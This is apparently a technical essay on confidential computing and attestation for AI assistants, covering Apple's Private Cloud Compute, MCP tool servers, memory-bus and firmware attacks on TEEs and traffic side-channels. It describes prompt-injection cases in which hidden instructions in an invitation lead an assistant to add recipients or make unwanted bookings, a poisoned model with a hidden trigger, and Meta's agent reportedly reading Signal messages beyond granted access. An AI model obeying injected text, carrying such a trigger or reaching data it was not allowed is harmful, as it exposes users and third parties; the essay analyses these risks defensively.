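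The last adversary is a government that compels the designer. An assistant that sees everything a person writes and can send its own messages could detect crimes and report them. Green cites British rules for encrypted messengers and Apple's 2021 plan to check users' photos for child abuse material as signs that this is plausible. He thinks a helpful assistant, an advertising bot and a government spy differ mainly in their prompts and perhaps some fine-tuning. According to Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane*, Udbhav Tiwari of the encrypted messaging app Signal warned Politico of a related risk, that governments could ask companies for the data that agents collect and would no longer need to break encryption or plant spyware.

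Green allows that engineers may eventually find technical defenses against the stranger's attacks. He sees no cryptographic remedy against the designer or the government, so any protection from them has to come from law, politics and corporate incentives. That may be slightly too pessimistic about the designer. If a company publishes its attested software, including the prompt and the orchestrator, researchers can look for an instruction to upload thirty facts.

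Signal's objection to confidential computing is close to Green's point about the designer. Over the past year Google and Apple have added operating system features that can read the contents of apps, partly by analysing the screen, as Klosowski (2026) explains in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*. On 20 November 2026 Signal announced it would restrict those features inside its own app. Signal argues that confidential computing does not fully address the problem because platform companies still decide which privacy guarantees to offer, according to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026).

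### Replies to Green

Green may underrate the danger from whoever runs the servers. Bursell worries that someone with access to the server could steal keys, change an agent's "mission" or tamper with the itinerary it returns to the user. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, a submission to the US standards institute, adds that agents keep sensitive context in memory for long periods, which gives a malicious host more to steal. A stolen key also does more harm when it carries more privileges, and the consortium expects attackers to target payment keys as agents begin to pay for services.

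Microsoft seems to treat its own insiders as a serious threat. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) reports that the company has moved token signing, payment processing and licensing keys into confidential computing to protect them from its own infrastructure. Microsoft also sells the technology, but moving its most sensitive services is stronger evidence of that concern than a marketing claim would be.

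An operator can also become a threat against its will. In May 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT users' logs, including deleted chats, according to an Ars Technica article on SoylentNews. The article describes Confer, an AI assistant from Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, which uses TEEs so that the operator has no readable conversations to hand over. In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz similarly argues for a "credible technical floor" beneath any legal privilege for conversations with AI. He notes that people who do not feel safe asking about a worrying symptom may not ask.

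This partly answers Green's point about governments. A service that keeps nothing readable has little to surrender when a court demands past conversations. Memory secrecy does not protect against a different threat, an order to change the software so that it starts keeping or reporting conversations.

Some critics doubt that the hardware can stop even the operator. Gillmor of the American Civil Liberties Union, writing as dkg in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, argues that confidential cloud computing has shaky foundations, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. If he is right, the case for confidential computing is weaker than Green thinks, but Green's warnings about the other adversaries are unaffected.

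A more modest reply is that hardware protection is necessary but not sufficient. At the consortium's 2026 summit, Bursell described a hardware boundary as the floor beneath everything else. Raghu Yeluri of Intel conceded that an agent can run exactly the right code and still be corrupted by what enters its context. He also expected attackers to plant dormant manipulations in an agent's long-term memory. Forough and colleagues likewise consider hardware protection necessary for many deployments but only one part of a larger design. This position is sound, and holding it means accepting most of what Green wrote.

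In its submission to NIST, the consortium claims that running tool servers in TEEs prevents "tool poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts a tool or its description to mislead the model. The claim holds if the attacker is an operator who alters the tool after its owner has approved it. But if the tool's author wrote the malicious description, attestation will confirm that the malicious version is running. The consortium also warns in the submission that a vulnerable tool server inside a TEE puts the confidentiality of the whole workload at risk, which is hard to reconcile with its broader claim.

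The reply most specific to Siri came from a reader commenting under Green's essay. The reader had gathered, from sources they had not kept, that the orchestrator runs on the phone, that Siri's general knowledge comes from an index Apple maintains, and that the models have no access to the public internet. Bookings might then go through apps the user has installed. Apple's documents support the claim about the orchestrator fairly well but don't settle whether the models can access the public internet.

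If the reader is right, a stranger has fewer options. A misled model could not send the dinner messages to a web address the attacker chose, because every release would have to go through an installed app or one of Apple's services. But mail, messaging and calendar apps can reach almost anyone, so an attacker could still try to get the assistant to email the messages. Restricting actions to installed apps also does not protect against a designer who runs the search service, or a government with power over that designer. The reader suggested that app intents might protect against prompt tampering, but could not explain how.

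### People who agreed to nothing

Much of the data in the dinner request is about people other than the user. Mike, the guest in Green's example who cannot eat Sichuan pepper, told a friend about his allergy but did not choose the friend's assistant or accept its terms. The same messages may reveal that Mike is having an affair. The model has access to both facts and has to identify the allergy as the only one relevant to choosing a restaurant.

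A TEE hides both Mike's and the host's messages from the operator, but only the host's phone checks the attestation, and only the host can confirm or cancel an action. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that secure messaging apps assume each end of a conversation is private to the people taking part. AI features make that boundary less clear.

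Meta's AI agent, Muse, is a real example. Shivam, in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy*, summarises a Reuters investigation from November 2026. A Meta employee complained that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's Signal message, though she said she had not given it access to other apps. Reuters, working with Signal and the AI Now Institute, found that Muse could read Signal messages through notifications on Android, and through screenshots and accessibility permissions on a Mac, but did not reproduce this on an iPhone. Meta replied that Muse uses only permissions that users explicitly grant, and that some of the employees' reports involved hallucinations by the model. Even on Meta's account, only the person who installed Muse gave it permission, not the people who wrote to her.

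Careful settings on Mike's own phone would not solve this, because a chat appears on every participant's screen. It's FOSS's *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri* reports Signal's warning that an assistant on any one of those phones can expose everyone in the conversation.

Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) note in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that no technology can stop a friend from disclosing a secret. With an assistant, though, the friend may not know that the disclosure happened. They recommend that AI features in encrypted apps stay off until users choose them, and they list the consent of a whole group among the problems designers have to consider.

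Knodel and colleagues also set a strict test for AI processing outside the user's device. No third party should be able to see or use encrypted content, or anything derived from it, and a user's content should be used only to fulfill that user's requests. The dinner example appears to fail the first requirement. If the assistant learned of Mike's allergy from an encrypted message, the query "restaurants without Sichuan pepper" is derived from that message, and the search service can read it. The second requirement may allow the assistant to use Mike's message to answer the host's request, so it gives Mike little protection.

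A threat model can account for these people by recording whom each item of data is about, as well as who supplied it. When an item concerns someone other than the user, the user's confirmation establishes only the user's consent. A designer may then leave the item out of a release or send a less revealing version, such as a search by cuisine that does not mention the allergy.

### Stating a guarantee in five parts

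A claim that data "stays private" is too vague to check because there are so many possible adversaries. A usable guarantee specifies the asset to protect, a property such as secrecy or integrity, an adversary, a place where the guarantee holds, and a condition that must be true.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review of the TEE system that Meta built to run AI on WhatsApp messages. Before launch, the auditors found several vulnerabilities that compromised the app's privacy model, all of which Meta has since patched. They concluded that any input the attestation does not measure, and any missing check, can become a vulnerability. Secure hardware is therefore not a sufficient condition, because the software and the attestation checks also have to be right.

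The table applies the form to the planning step of the dinner and to Bursell's claim that confidential computing lets people who interact with agents "be sure that they have not been compromised or their data exfiltrated".

| Part | True guarantee | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The message excerpts that the phone sends to the model | Agents and their data |
| Property | Secrecy | No compromise and no theft of data |
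| Adversary | Google, as infrastructure operator | Not stated, so apparently anyone |
| Place | The memory of the attested servers | Not stated, so apparently anywhere |
| Condition | The phone checks the attestation correctly, the attested software does not leak the excerpts, and nobody defeats the TEE's hardware protections | Not stated |

The guarantee is that Google cannot read the message excerpts in the attested servers' memory, provided that the phone checks the attestation correctly, the software does not leak the excerpts and nobody defeats the hardware. It does not cover the restaurant, the search service or a stranger's invitation, each of which needs its own entry.

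Bursell was discussing people with access to the host machine, and his claim is defensible if it is limited to them. Someone who controls the host cannot alter an agent's code or read its keys inside the TEE, under the same conditions. But an agent that has read a malicious email could still send its data to the attacker, and its attestation would not change.

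## Checking what an attestation proves about an assistant

The guarantee that Google cannot read the dinner messages depends on the phone checking the server's attestation correctly. That check has several parts, and an attacker can exploit any that the phone skips. Even a complete check covers only what the hardware measured, which may leave out the assistant's prompt, its tools or the rules about where it can send data.

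### The exchange between phone and server

The phone's challenge is a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The hardware signs a report containing the nonce, the TEE's public key, the software measurements and the firmware version. The phone should check the signature and nonce, compare the measurements with its list of allowed software, and confirm that the firmware includes the latest security fixes. It then encrypts the request with the public key from the report.

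If the report left out the public key, a dishonest operator could run the approved software in one genuine TEE and put an ordinary server in front of it. The server would forward the phone's nonce to the TEE, collect a genuine report, and send it to the phone with its own public key. Every signature would be valid, and the phone would encrypt the dinner messages to the operator.

Without a nonce, the operator could replay an old report. If the report contains a public key, replaying it does not by itself expose any data, because only the original TEE held the private key. But a replay can expose data if someone has since extracted that private key, perhaps through a bug that the provider fixed months ago. A replay also does harm if the verifier treats the report as permission for something else, such as releasing the password for a booking account over a separate connection.

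Some systems reuse a report instead of answering a new challenge each time. Phala's *dstack security update attestation pipeline hardening* describes such a design in dstack, the company's software for running applications in TEEs. The attestation authenticates the key behind a certificate, and Phala treats the certificate's freshness as a design tradeoff. A threat model for such a system should record how long a certificate stays valid.

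If the phone skips the patch check, it may trust a genuine chip whose firmware has a publicly known flaw. The attestation report is accurate, but an attacker who exploits the flaw may be able to read the TEE's memory. To detect vulnerable firmware, the verifier needs a current list of unsafe versions. For Intel processors, that information often comes through a caching server called a PCCS, and dstack's default settings did not verify that server's identity until Phala changed them. Phala rated the problem as low severity, which seems fair because Intel signs the information, so an impostor could not forge it but might be able to supply an outdated copy.

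All of these checks assume that nobody has extracted a chip's signing key and used it to forge reports.

### What the measurements should cover

An assistant's behaviour depends on more than its program code. The table lists five other components a reviewer should ask about, and what Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) and other systems reveal about each.

| Component | What a malicious change could do | Do deployed systems measure it? |
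|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Change which actions the model chooses | PCC gives model files the same integrity protection as code |
| System prompt | Redirect the assistant with one sentence | Not where the user's device supplies it, as it apparently did in earlier PCC features |
| Tool list | Add a new way to send data out | Only if the list is part of the measured software; ordinary tool servers declare their own |
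| Action checks | Let a harmful tool call through | Only if they run inside the TEE; a confirmation screen on the phone does not |
| Outgoing network rules | Open a route to an attacker | Only if no unmeasured setting can change them; one PCC logging route failed this test |

The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model. According to Apple's original announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone builds each request from a prompt, a choice of model and some settings. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the device has considerable control over the request. They disabled a Mac's security protections, sent their own requests to Apple's server model and, in one experiment, changed the system prompt. For such features, the user depends on the device's operating system to supply the right instructions,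 and the server's attestation does not cover that.

It is harder to tell where tools run. Apple expanded its PCC Security Guide on 7 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks changes to companies' documents. The new contents list, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, includes a PCC Agent, which coordinates tool calls across PCC servers, and a Multi-Turn Agent, which keeps limited state between requests over a persistent connection. At least some orchestration therefore happens in Apple's cloud, so a diagram that puts all of it on the phone is incomplete. The headings do not show whether Siri AI uses these agents to plan a dinner, and Google Cloud does not appear in any of them.

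Attestation should cover the code of both agents, since they are PCC software. But the guide also describes settings and files that Apple can send to running servers. A reviewer should find out whether each rule that limits what an agent can do is part of the measured code or one of these settings. Omega, the research platform that checks tools before an agent can use them, also measures models and their add-ons.

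### An altered server with an unchanged attestation

The PCC flaw that Sentry reported in July 2026 shows the danger of unmeasured files. When a PCC server starts, a program called darwin-init installs signed software bundles, running with full administrative rights before the usual protections are active. Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, built an archive containing a valid bundle, so that the installation would succeed, and added files whose names placed them elsewhere on the disk. One of these files switched on a logging service and sent its output to his machine.

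Two safeguards could have stopped him, but the function meant to validate the bundle's configuration was empty in Apple's published source code, and whoever supplied the configuration could leave out the check on each bundle's hash.

The logs included the app that made each request, the type of task and the number of tokens, which tracked the length of the prompt, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*. They did not contain the text of any request. Selmanaj then compared the attestations of an altered server and a clean one and found them identical. Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* explains that the attestation covered the software that darwin-init had installed but not files that arrived by another route.

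Selmanaj worked only in Apple's research environment, and Apple has fixed the flaw. MITRE's official record, *CVE 2026 20685*, describes the attacker as someone in a privileged network position, so a stranger with a malicious web page could not have exploited the flaw. But an infrastructure operator is privileged by definition and is the adversary that attestation is supposed to expose. A server should either measure every file that can change its behaviour or ignore files it has not measured.

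### What a measurement reveals about a model

A measurement is a fingerprint that identifies a file. If the phone receives the fingerprint it expects, the server has loaded the weights that the provider approved. The fingerprint does not show whether an assistant running on those weights will follow hidden instructions in an invitation or tell a colleague about a hospital appointment. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, whether the change makes the model safer or more dangerous.

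Attestation also cannot detect tampering that happened before the measurement. Suppose someone corrupts the training data so that the model adds an extra recipient to any invitation that mentions a merger. The provider trains the model, measures it and approves it. Attestation then confirms that each server is running the approved model, even though that model is corrupted. The same applies if a malicious software library is added to the orchestrator's code before the build. The provider has to control its training data and build process to prevent such tampering, and run tests to look for it.

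Evidence about behaviour has to come from running the model. Dittmar and colleagues gave Apple's server model identical job applications under different names, and it declined to choose between them. When they changed the system prompt to force a choice, it always picked the first applicant on the list, whatever the name. No attestation report could have revealed this bias. They also repeated some of their benchmark questions over several months to check that Apple had not changed the model.

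### Private Cloud Compute's public log

If Apple sent each phone a separate list of allowed server software, it could send one person a list that included a version that spies on them. A transparency log makes this much harder to hide. transparency.dev describes such a log as an append-only list that is the same for everyone, with short cryptographic proofs that an entry is in it and that nobody has rewritten earlier entries. If a phone requires proof that a server's software is in the log before trusting the server, the log's operator can't later deny having listed that software.

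Apple committed to publishing the measurements of all code that runs on PCC in a log of this kind. A phone encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match an entry. Apple also promised to publish the binaries, the compiled programs that the servers run, within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if relevant software updates come out first. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple released tools for checking the log and running each release in a virtual machine on a Mac, and offered up to $100,000 to anyone who could run unattested code on PCC.

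A researcher can compare a published binary with the log to confirm it is the right file, but understanding the file is much harder. Apple publishes source code for only part of the system, and outsiders cannot compile that code into an identical binary, as Dittmar and colleagues point out. The binaries also lack symbols, the names of functions and variables that make compiled code easier to follow.

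Dittmar and colleagues found one place where the servers did not behave as the published source code suggests. Phones use anonymous tokens to show they are entitled to use PCC, and the source code includes a check of the signature on the long-lived token. When the researchers replaced that signature with zeros, the servers still answered if the request also carried a valid one-time token.

The token check was probably missing because a setting disabled it. Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* (2026) reports that researchers at Ohio State University found the check was controlled by a flag that is off by default. Apple had described the check as reserved for future measures against abuse. Its absence does not expose anyone's messages, but it shows that source code alone is not enough to establish what a server does, because a setting can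 determine which parts of the code run.

A phone also needs to verify that a key belongs to a real PCC server. Apple certifies each server before it goes into service, and the accounting firm EY audited that process for the year ending April 2026. Each server must pass five checks, and several people must approve the result before an offline authority signs its certificate. During this process, Apple compares the server's software with the log.

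EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective. It gave no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services and did not examine the physical security that Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC provide at data centres Apple uses. The audit describes servers with Apple's own chips, and the period it covered ended before Apple announced the extension to Google Cloud.

### Checking Google's hardware

Apple's hardware ledger for Google Cloud defends against substituted machines. A genuine Intel processor signs valid reports wherever it is, including in a laboratory where someone has attached probes to its memory. A verifier that accepts only machines in the ledger would reject that processor's reports, and adding the processor to the ledger would leave a permanent record. Apple did not specify in its June announcement whether the phone checks the ledger itself or relies on another system to do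 so.

Apple requires two independent roots of trust, which protects against the failure of one vendor. If there were only one root, an attacker who stole that vendor's signing key could fabricate a convincing report. The second root means the attacker would also have to defeat the other vendor's hardware.

Apple has not published which vendors vouch for which components. This matters because Google makes the Titan chip and also runs the machines. When Titan is one of the two roots of trust, protection against Google depends on the other vendor.

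Outsiders may be able to examine parts of the Google system more easily than Apple's own. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source host stack for PCC so that others can inspect it. Apple has also promised researchers access to live PCC servers in a research mode, which would let them test real hardware as well as a virtual machine.

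### Who can sign new software

Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide to designing these logs, treats reading a log and adding to it as separate permissions. Anyone can inspect PCC's log, but phones trust only software that Apple has approved, whether it runs on Apple's servers or Google's. This prevents Google from introducing its own version, but it also makes Apple the obvious company for a government to compel.

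Suppose a court secretly orders Apple to keep every conversation that mentions a certain name. Apple changes the software, signs the new version and adds its measurement to the log, because phones would not use it otherwise. Anyone watching the log can see the new entry immediately, but every routine update produces one too, and the measurement doesn't show what changed. Researchers may wait up to 90 days for the binary. They then have to find a small change in a large program without symbols, and the order may have served its purpose before they do.

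PCC's protection against targeting would not help much, because the compelled version would run on every server. That version could search each request after decryption and keep only those containing the name. But the permanent record creates a risk of discovery, which may deter some governments and strengthen Apple's case for resisting an order.

A compelled change to the model would be even harder to recognise. Apple's research environment launched with demonstration models, and Dittmar and colleagues note that the production models are not openly accessible. Even a researcher who had the weights could not find an instruction to report crimes by reading through them. Green expects a government spy to differ from a helpful assistant in its prompts and fine-tuning, and a software log reveals very little about either.

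An order could also target the phone, which PCC's log does not cover. The phone's operating system controls which attestations the phone accepts and what else it sends, so a compelled iOS update could send a second copy of the dinner messages to an ordinary server while PCC continued to pass every check.

Apple could strengthen the log by publishing binaries before phones accept them and by making its builds reproducible. However, early publication could let attackers study a security fix while servers were still running the flawed version. Requiring an independent organisation to sign each release too would make secret changes harder, especially if that organisation were in another country. The two hardware roots do not serve this purpose, because Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American companies, as Apple is, and their chips attest to the machine, not to whether Apple's software is acceptable.

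### Attesting the tool servers

Assistants often rely on tools that other companies run, and many connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In MCP, the assistant's application is called the host, and each tool provider runs a server. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) notes that a server on the user's own machine shares the host's trust boundary, while a remote server needs the same protections as any other web service.

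*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) says that MCP standardises messages but not trust. The host reads whatever tool list a server declares, and the protocol gives the host no way to know which servers it should use. According to *Exposed by Design* (2026), the model then treats the tool descriptions as trusted context when it decides what to send. A malicious booking server could therefore mislead the assistant before it calls any of the server's tools.

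*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an extension to MCP. A certificate authority signs a list of what each server may do, and every message carries a code that ties it to that server, with a timestamp and a nonce to prevent replays. In MCP, a server can send the host's model text to complete and label that text as the user's own words. AttestMCP marks the text with its real origin. It also requires the user's permission before data from one server goes to another.

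To get an AttestMCP certificate, a commercial provider proves that it controls a web domain, and an open-source developer proves control of an account in a software registry. Despite its name, AttestMCP does not use hardware evidence. Neither proof involves measuring the code that the server runs, so an operator who altered a certified server would keep its certificate.

Maloyan and Namiot tested the extension in 847 attack scenarios with five MCP servers. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and compares it with the percentage when the assistant called tools directly, without MCP.

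| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server exploiting another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Server text posing as the user's | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The delay was small, with a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message before caching. The three models in the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. The comparison between designs is more useful. AttestMCP did better than both direct calls and ordinary MCP, which suggests that much of the benefit came from its restrictions on data flow.

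The main result for one server exploiting another, an 8.7% attack success rate, probably reflects a policy of blocking all data movement between servers. AttestMCP's default is to ask the user before data moves. In a separate comparison of isolation levels, 31.7% of attacks succeeded under that default, and the assistant completed 87.4% of its tasks. Blocking all movement cut successful attacks to 8.7%, the same as in the main results, but the assistant then completed only 61.8% of its tasks, compared with 94.2% when nothing was blocked. With all movement blocked, the dinner request would fail if the calendar and the booking service were on separate servers, because the assistant could not carry the date from one to the other.

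Maloyan and Namiot also assumed that users read permission requests carefully and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. They acknowledge that a certified server can still supply malicious content, which accounts for most of the attacks that got through.

Metere's own extension lets the host decide which servers to admit and which of their tools the agent may use. He built it so that his company's agent could work with Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Forough and colleagues suggest combining AttestMCP with hardware attestation of the server, but found no standard way for a host to verify that an MCP server is running in a TEE.

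### Trust along a chain of agents

A PCC server can already validate another PCC server's attestation on behalf of the phone, which Apple's guide calls transitive trust. This can work because the phone has verified the code that does the checking, and Apple sets the policy for every server involved.

A chain that runs from the user's assistant to a booking company's agent and then to a restaurant's tool server has no common policy on which software to accept. The booking company might accept restaurant software that the user would reject because it keeps guests' dietary details. Forough and colleagues write that current attestation mainly connects two parties, and that no TEE architecture natively extends it along a chain. Whether the user can rely on the booking agent's check of the restaurant depends on what the agent verified and whether it had the authority to vouch for others. The evidence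 also has to be recent at every link, and the user needs a way to learn whether a certificate or permission has since been withdrawn.

Even if the user trusts every program in the chain, one program can still send another a wrong request. Suppose the host's assistant and the booking agent run in separate TEEs and verify each other's attestations. The assistant reads an invitation with hidden instructions, then asks the booking agent to reserve a private room at another restaurant, pay a £400 deposit and forward the guest list. The two programs have correctly confirmed each other's identity, and the booking agent has also confirmed that nobody altered the request on the way. But neither has evidence that the host wanted this booking, because attestation identifies the assistant's code and doesn't show that a stranger's text shaped the request.

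The booking agent would also need evidence from the host, such as a signed permission for one table for six on Thursday with a deposit of no more than £50. It could then refuse the private room even though the request came from a genuine assistant. Attestation would still help confirm that the program presenting the permission was the one the host had chosen.

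## Testing the hardware and traffic assumptions

In 2025 and 2026, several research teams extracted the signing keys that attestation depends on, or forged attestation reports by other means, some with equipment that costs less than a phone. Other teams inferred what people were asking AI models from the size and timing of encrypted packets, without attacking the servers.

### Reading and altering encrypted memory

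Encrypted data passes between a server's processor and its memory chips over wires called the memory bus. An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket, where it can record or change that traffic. Three attacks published in autumn 2025 used interposers against TEEs.

WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads the traffic. Intel explains that the researchers built a dictionary that matched encrypted values to their contents. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reports that they used it to extract cryptographic keys from Intel's SGX on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory.

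Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, can also change the traffic. Its interposer silently redirects protected memory addresses, which lets an attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old data. It works against SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. KU Leuven puts the cost at less than 50 euros, while Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives $50 to $1,000 for the two attacks.

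The third attack worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe an interposer that hobbyists could build from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup. They extracted the key used to authenticate attestation reports from a fully patched Intel machine, and could then sign a valid report for software running without TEE protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, making a GPU workload outside any TEE appear protected.

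Chuang and colleagues trace the problem to a compromise in server chip design. Earlier SGX chips for personal computers had stronger safeguards but encrypted at most 512 MB of memory. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel adopted a scheme in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change this on existing chips.

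Both chip makers replied that physical attacks are outside their threat models. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected but does not change the company's position. SecurityWeek reported that after Battering RAM, Intel had pointed to a memory encryption feature on some Xeons that can add protection, and had urged customers to secure their machines physically.

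That reply is reasonable for a company that trusts its cloud provider and fears hackers, but it is much weaker when the provider is the adversary, because the provider also controls who enters the building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes the main confidential cloud products as collaborations between chip makers and cloud operators because TEEs are designed against attackers who control software. For the dinner request, the guarantee that Google cannot read the messages therefore depends partly on Google keeping its own staff away from the memory modules.

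### The 2026 attacks

DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, exploits the lack of a freshness guarantee, which means the processor can decrypt what it reads from memory but cannot check whether it is the latest version. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built an interposer board that makes some writes disappear, so a protected virtual machine continues with old data. On Intel TDX, they could put a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation. The effect on AMD's chips is more limited. The board runs at full memory speed and takes minutes to install. SC Media reports, in *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, that it costs under $200 and that the attacker must already control the server's software.

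Two other 2026 attacks, both on AMD's SEV-SNP, need no physical access, so the chip makers cannot dismiss them on that ground. Fabricked, from ETH Zurich, lets a cloud host with malicious start-up firmware read and write protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a 100% success rate. AMD has issued firmware updates.

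Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, went further on an older generation, the EPYC Milan, by extracting the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. They could then forge a report for any firmware version. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack begins with a flaw it had already disclosed. But the first step relies on code permanently built into the chip, and an attacker can reinstall old firmware to reach it. Checking the reported firmware version does not help either, since the forged report can name the newest one. A cautious verifier would have to refuse this generation of processor.

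| Attack | Hardware | What the attacker needs | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access, up to about $1,000 | Keys extracted | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Brief physical access, under 50 euros | Protected memory altered or replayed | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the host, under $1,000 | Intel attestation forged, signing keys extracted on AMD | Out of scope |
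| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Brief physical access and control of the host, under $200 | Full control and forged attestation on TDX | Out of scope |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's firmware | Memory exposed, attestation forged | Firmware updates |
| Shen and Qin's attack (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host and its firmware | Attestation forged for any version | No action |

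Apple's servers in Google Cloud use Intel TDX, so TEE.fail and DDRop apply most directly to them. An attacker would need to enter a Google data centre and open a machine there, so neither attack helps a stranger who sends the host a malicious invitation.

### Confidential GPUs and shared hardware

Outsiders know less about how well GPUs resist attack. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) identifies a gap in NVIDIA's B300 servers, where several customers can share the switches that connect the GPUs. A customer can verify that the GPUs are in confidential mode, but attestation does not yet cover the program that manages those switches or the routes it sets up.

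*GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells, to take control of an NVIDIA GPU and then its host. The researchers tampered with AI models and stole cryptographic keys. They demonstrated the whole attack on only one GPU, and the reviewers' summary published with the paper does not mention a break of confidential mode. The attack is a reason to test that mode against Rowhammer, but it does not show that the mode fails.

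Some attacks leave encryption intact and observe which parts of memory a program uses. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up pieces of the text in a table. *OTRO* (2026) shows that someone who can see which entries the tokenizer reads can reconstruct the prompt exactly, even when the tokenizer runs inside a TEE. The host's own software can observe these lookups, so the attack doesn't require an interposer. *OTRO* also proposes a tokenizer that hides its lookups. Other parts of a language model may leak information in similar ways, but Forough and colleagues found no systematic study of them inside TEEs.

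### What a broken server could do to an assistant

An attacker who can read a TEE's memory can read whatever is given to the model. On a server that only runs the model, that is limited to the excerpts the phone selected for the dinner. If the orchestrator runs there too, the attacker may also obtain the credentials for the host's mail and booking accounts, and can keep using them after the request ends.

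Forged attestation is worse because it lets the attacker send responses to the phone as well as read its data. Suppose the phone accepts a false server, which receives the dinner messages and returns a tool call that adds an extra recipient to the invitation. The call arrives over an encrypted channel from a server that passed every check, so the phone's own apps carry it out. Keeping the orchestrator on the phone stops the attacker from stealing the credentials, but the attacker can still misuse them through the phone.

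In a conversation with several steps, a false server could also ask for more data, which it couldn't do if it were only writing a single summary. It might return a call to search the user's messages for the word "password", which looks like any other search. The attacker sees the results if the same server handles the whole task, but not if the phone sends them to a newly chosen server for the next step.

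Data inside a genuine server can also become incorrect. If an attacker used an attack like DDRop on a machine running an orchestrator, the orchestrator might act on an old spending limit or a guest list that still includes someone the event's host removed. Nobody has demonstrated this on an assistant, but it follows from the fact that a program can't detect stale memory.

Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only machines on an approved list, such as Apple's hardware ledger, to keep out false servers. Their use of a borrowed NVIDIA report also shows that two roots of trust help only if the evidence proves that both chips are in the same machine.

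The connection can fail even when the keys are safe. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden examined attested TLS, which combines attestation with the web's standard encryption. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped an attack in which the client verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data to a malicious one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The article lists Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp among the affected systems, but not Apple's PCC, where the phone encrypts each request directly to keys that Apple has certified.

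### What encrypted traffic reveals

Many services stream a model's answer, sending each token (a word or part of one) as soon as the model produces it. A network observer, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can see each token's length and when it was sent without compromising any server. Encryption hides only the token's content, even if the server runs in a TEE.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much the size and timing of encrypted packets reveal about a prompt's topic. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the recorded sizes and timings to detect the target topic, holding back some phrasings for the test.

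They then projected the results to a network where about one conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic. For 17 of the 28 models, a classifier could catch a fifth of the target conversations without raising any false alarms. For eight of those 17, it could catch half, also without false alarms.

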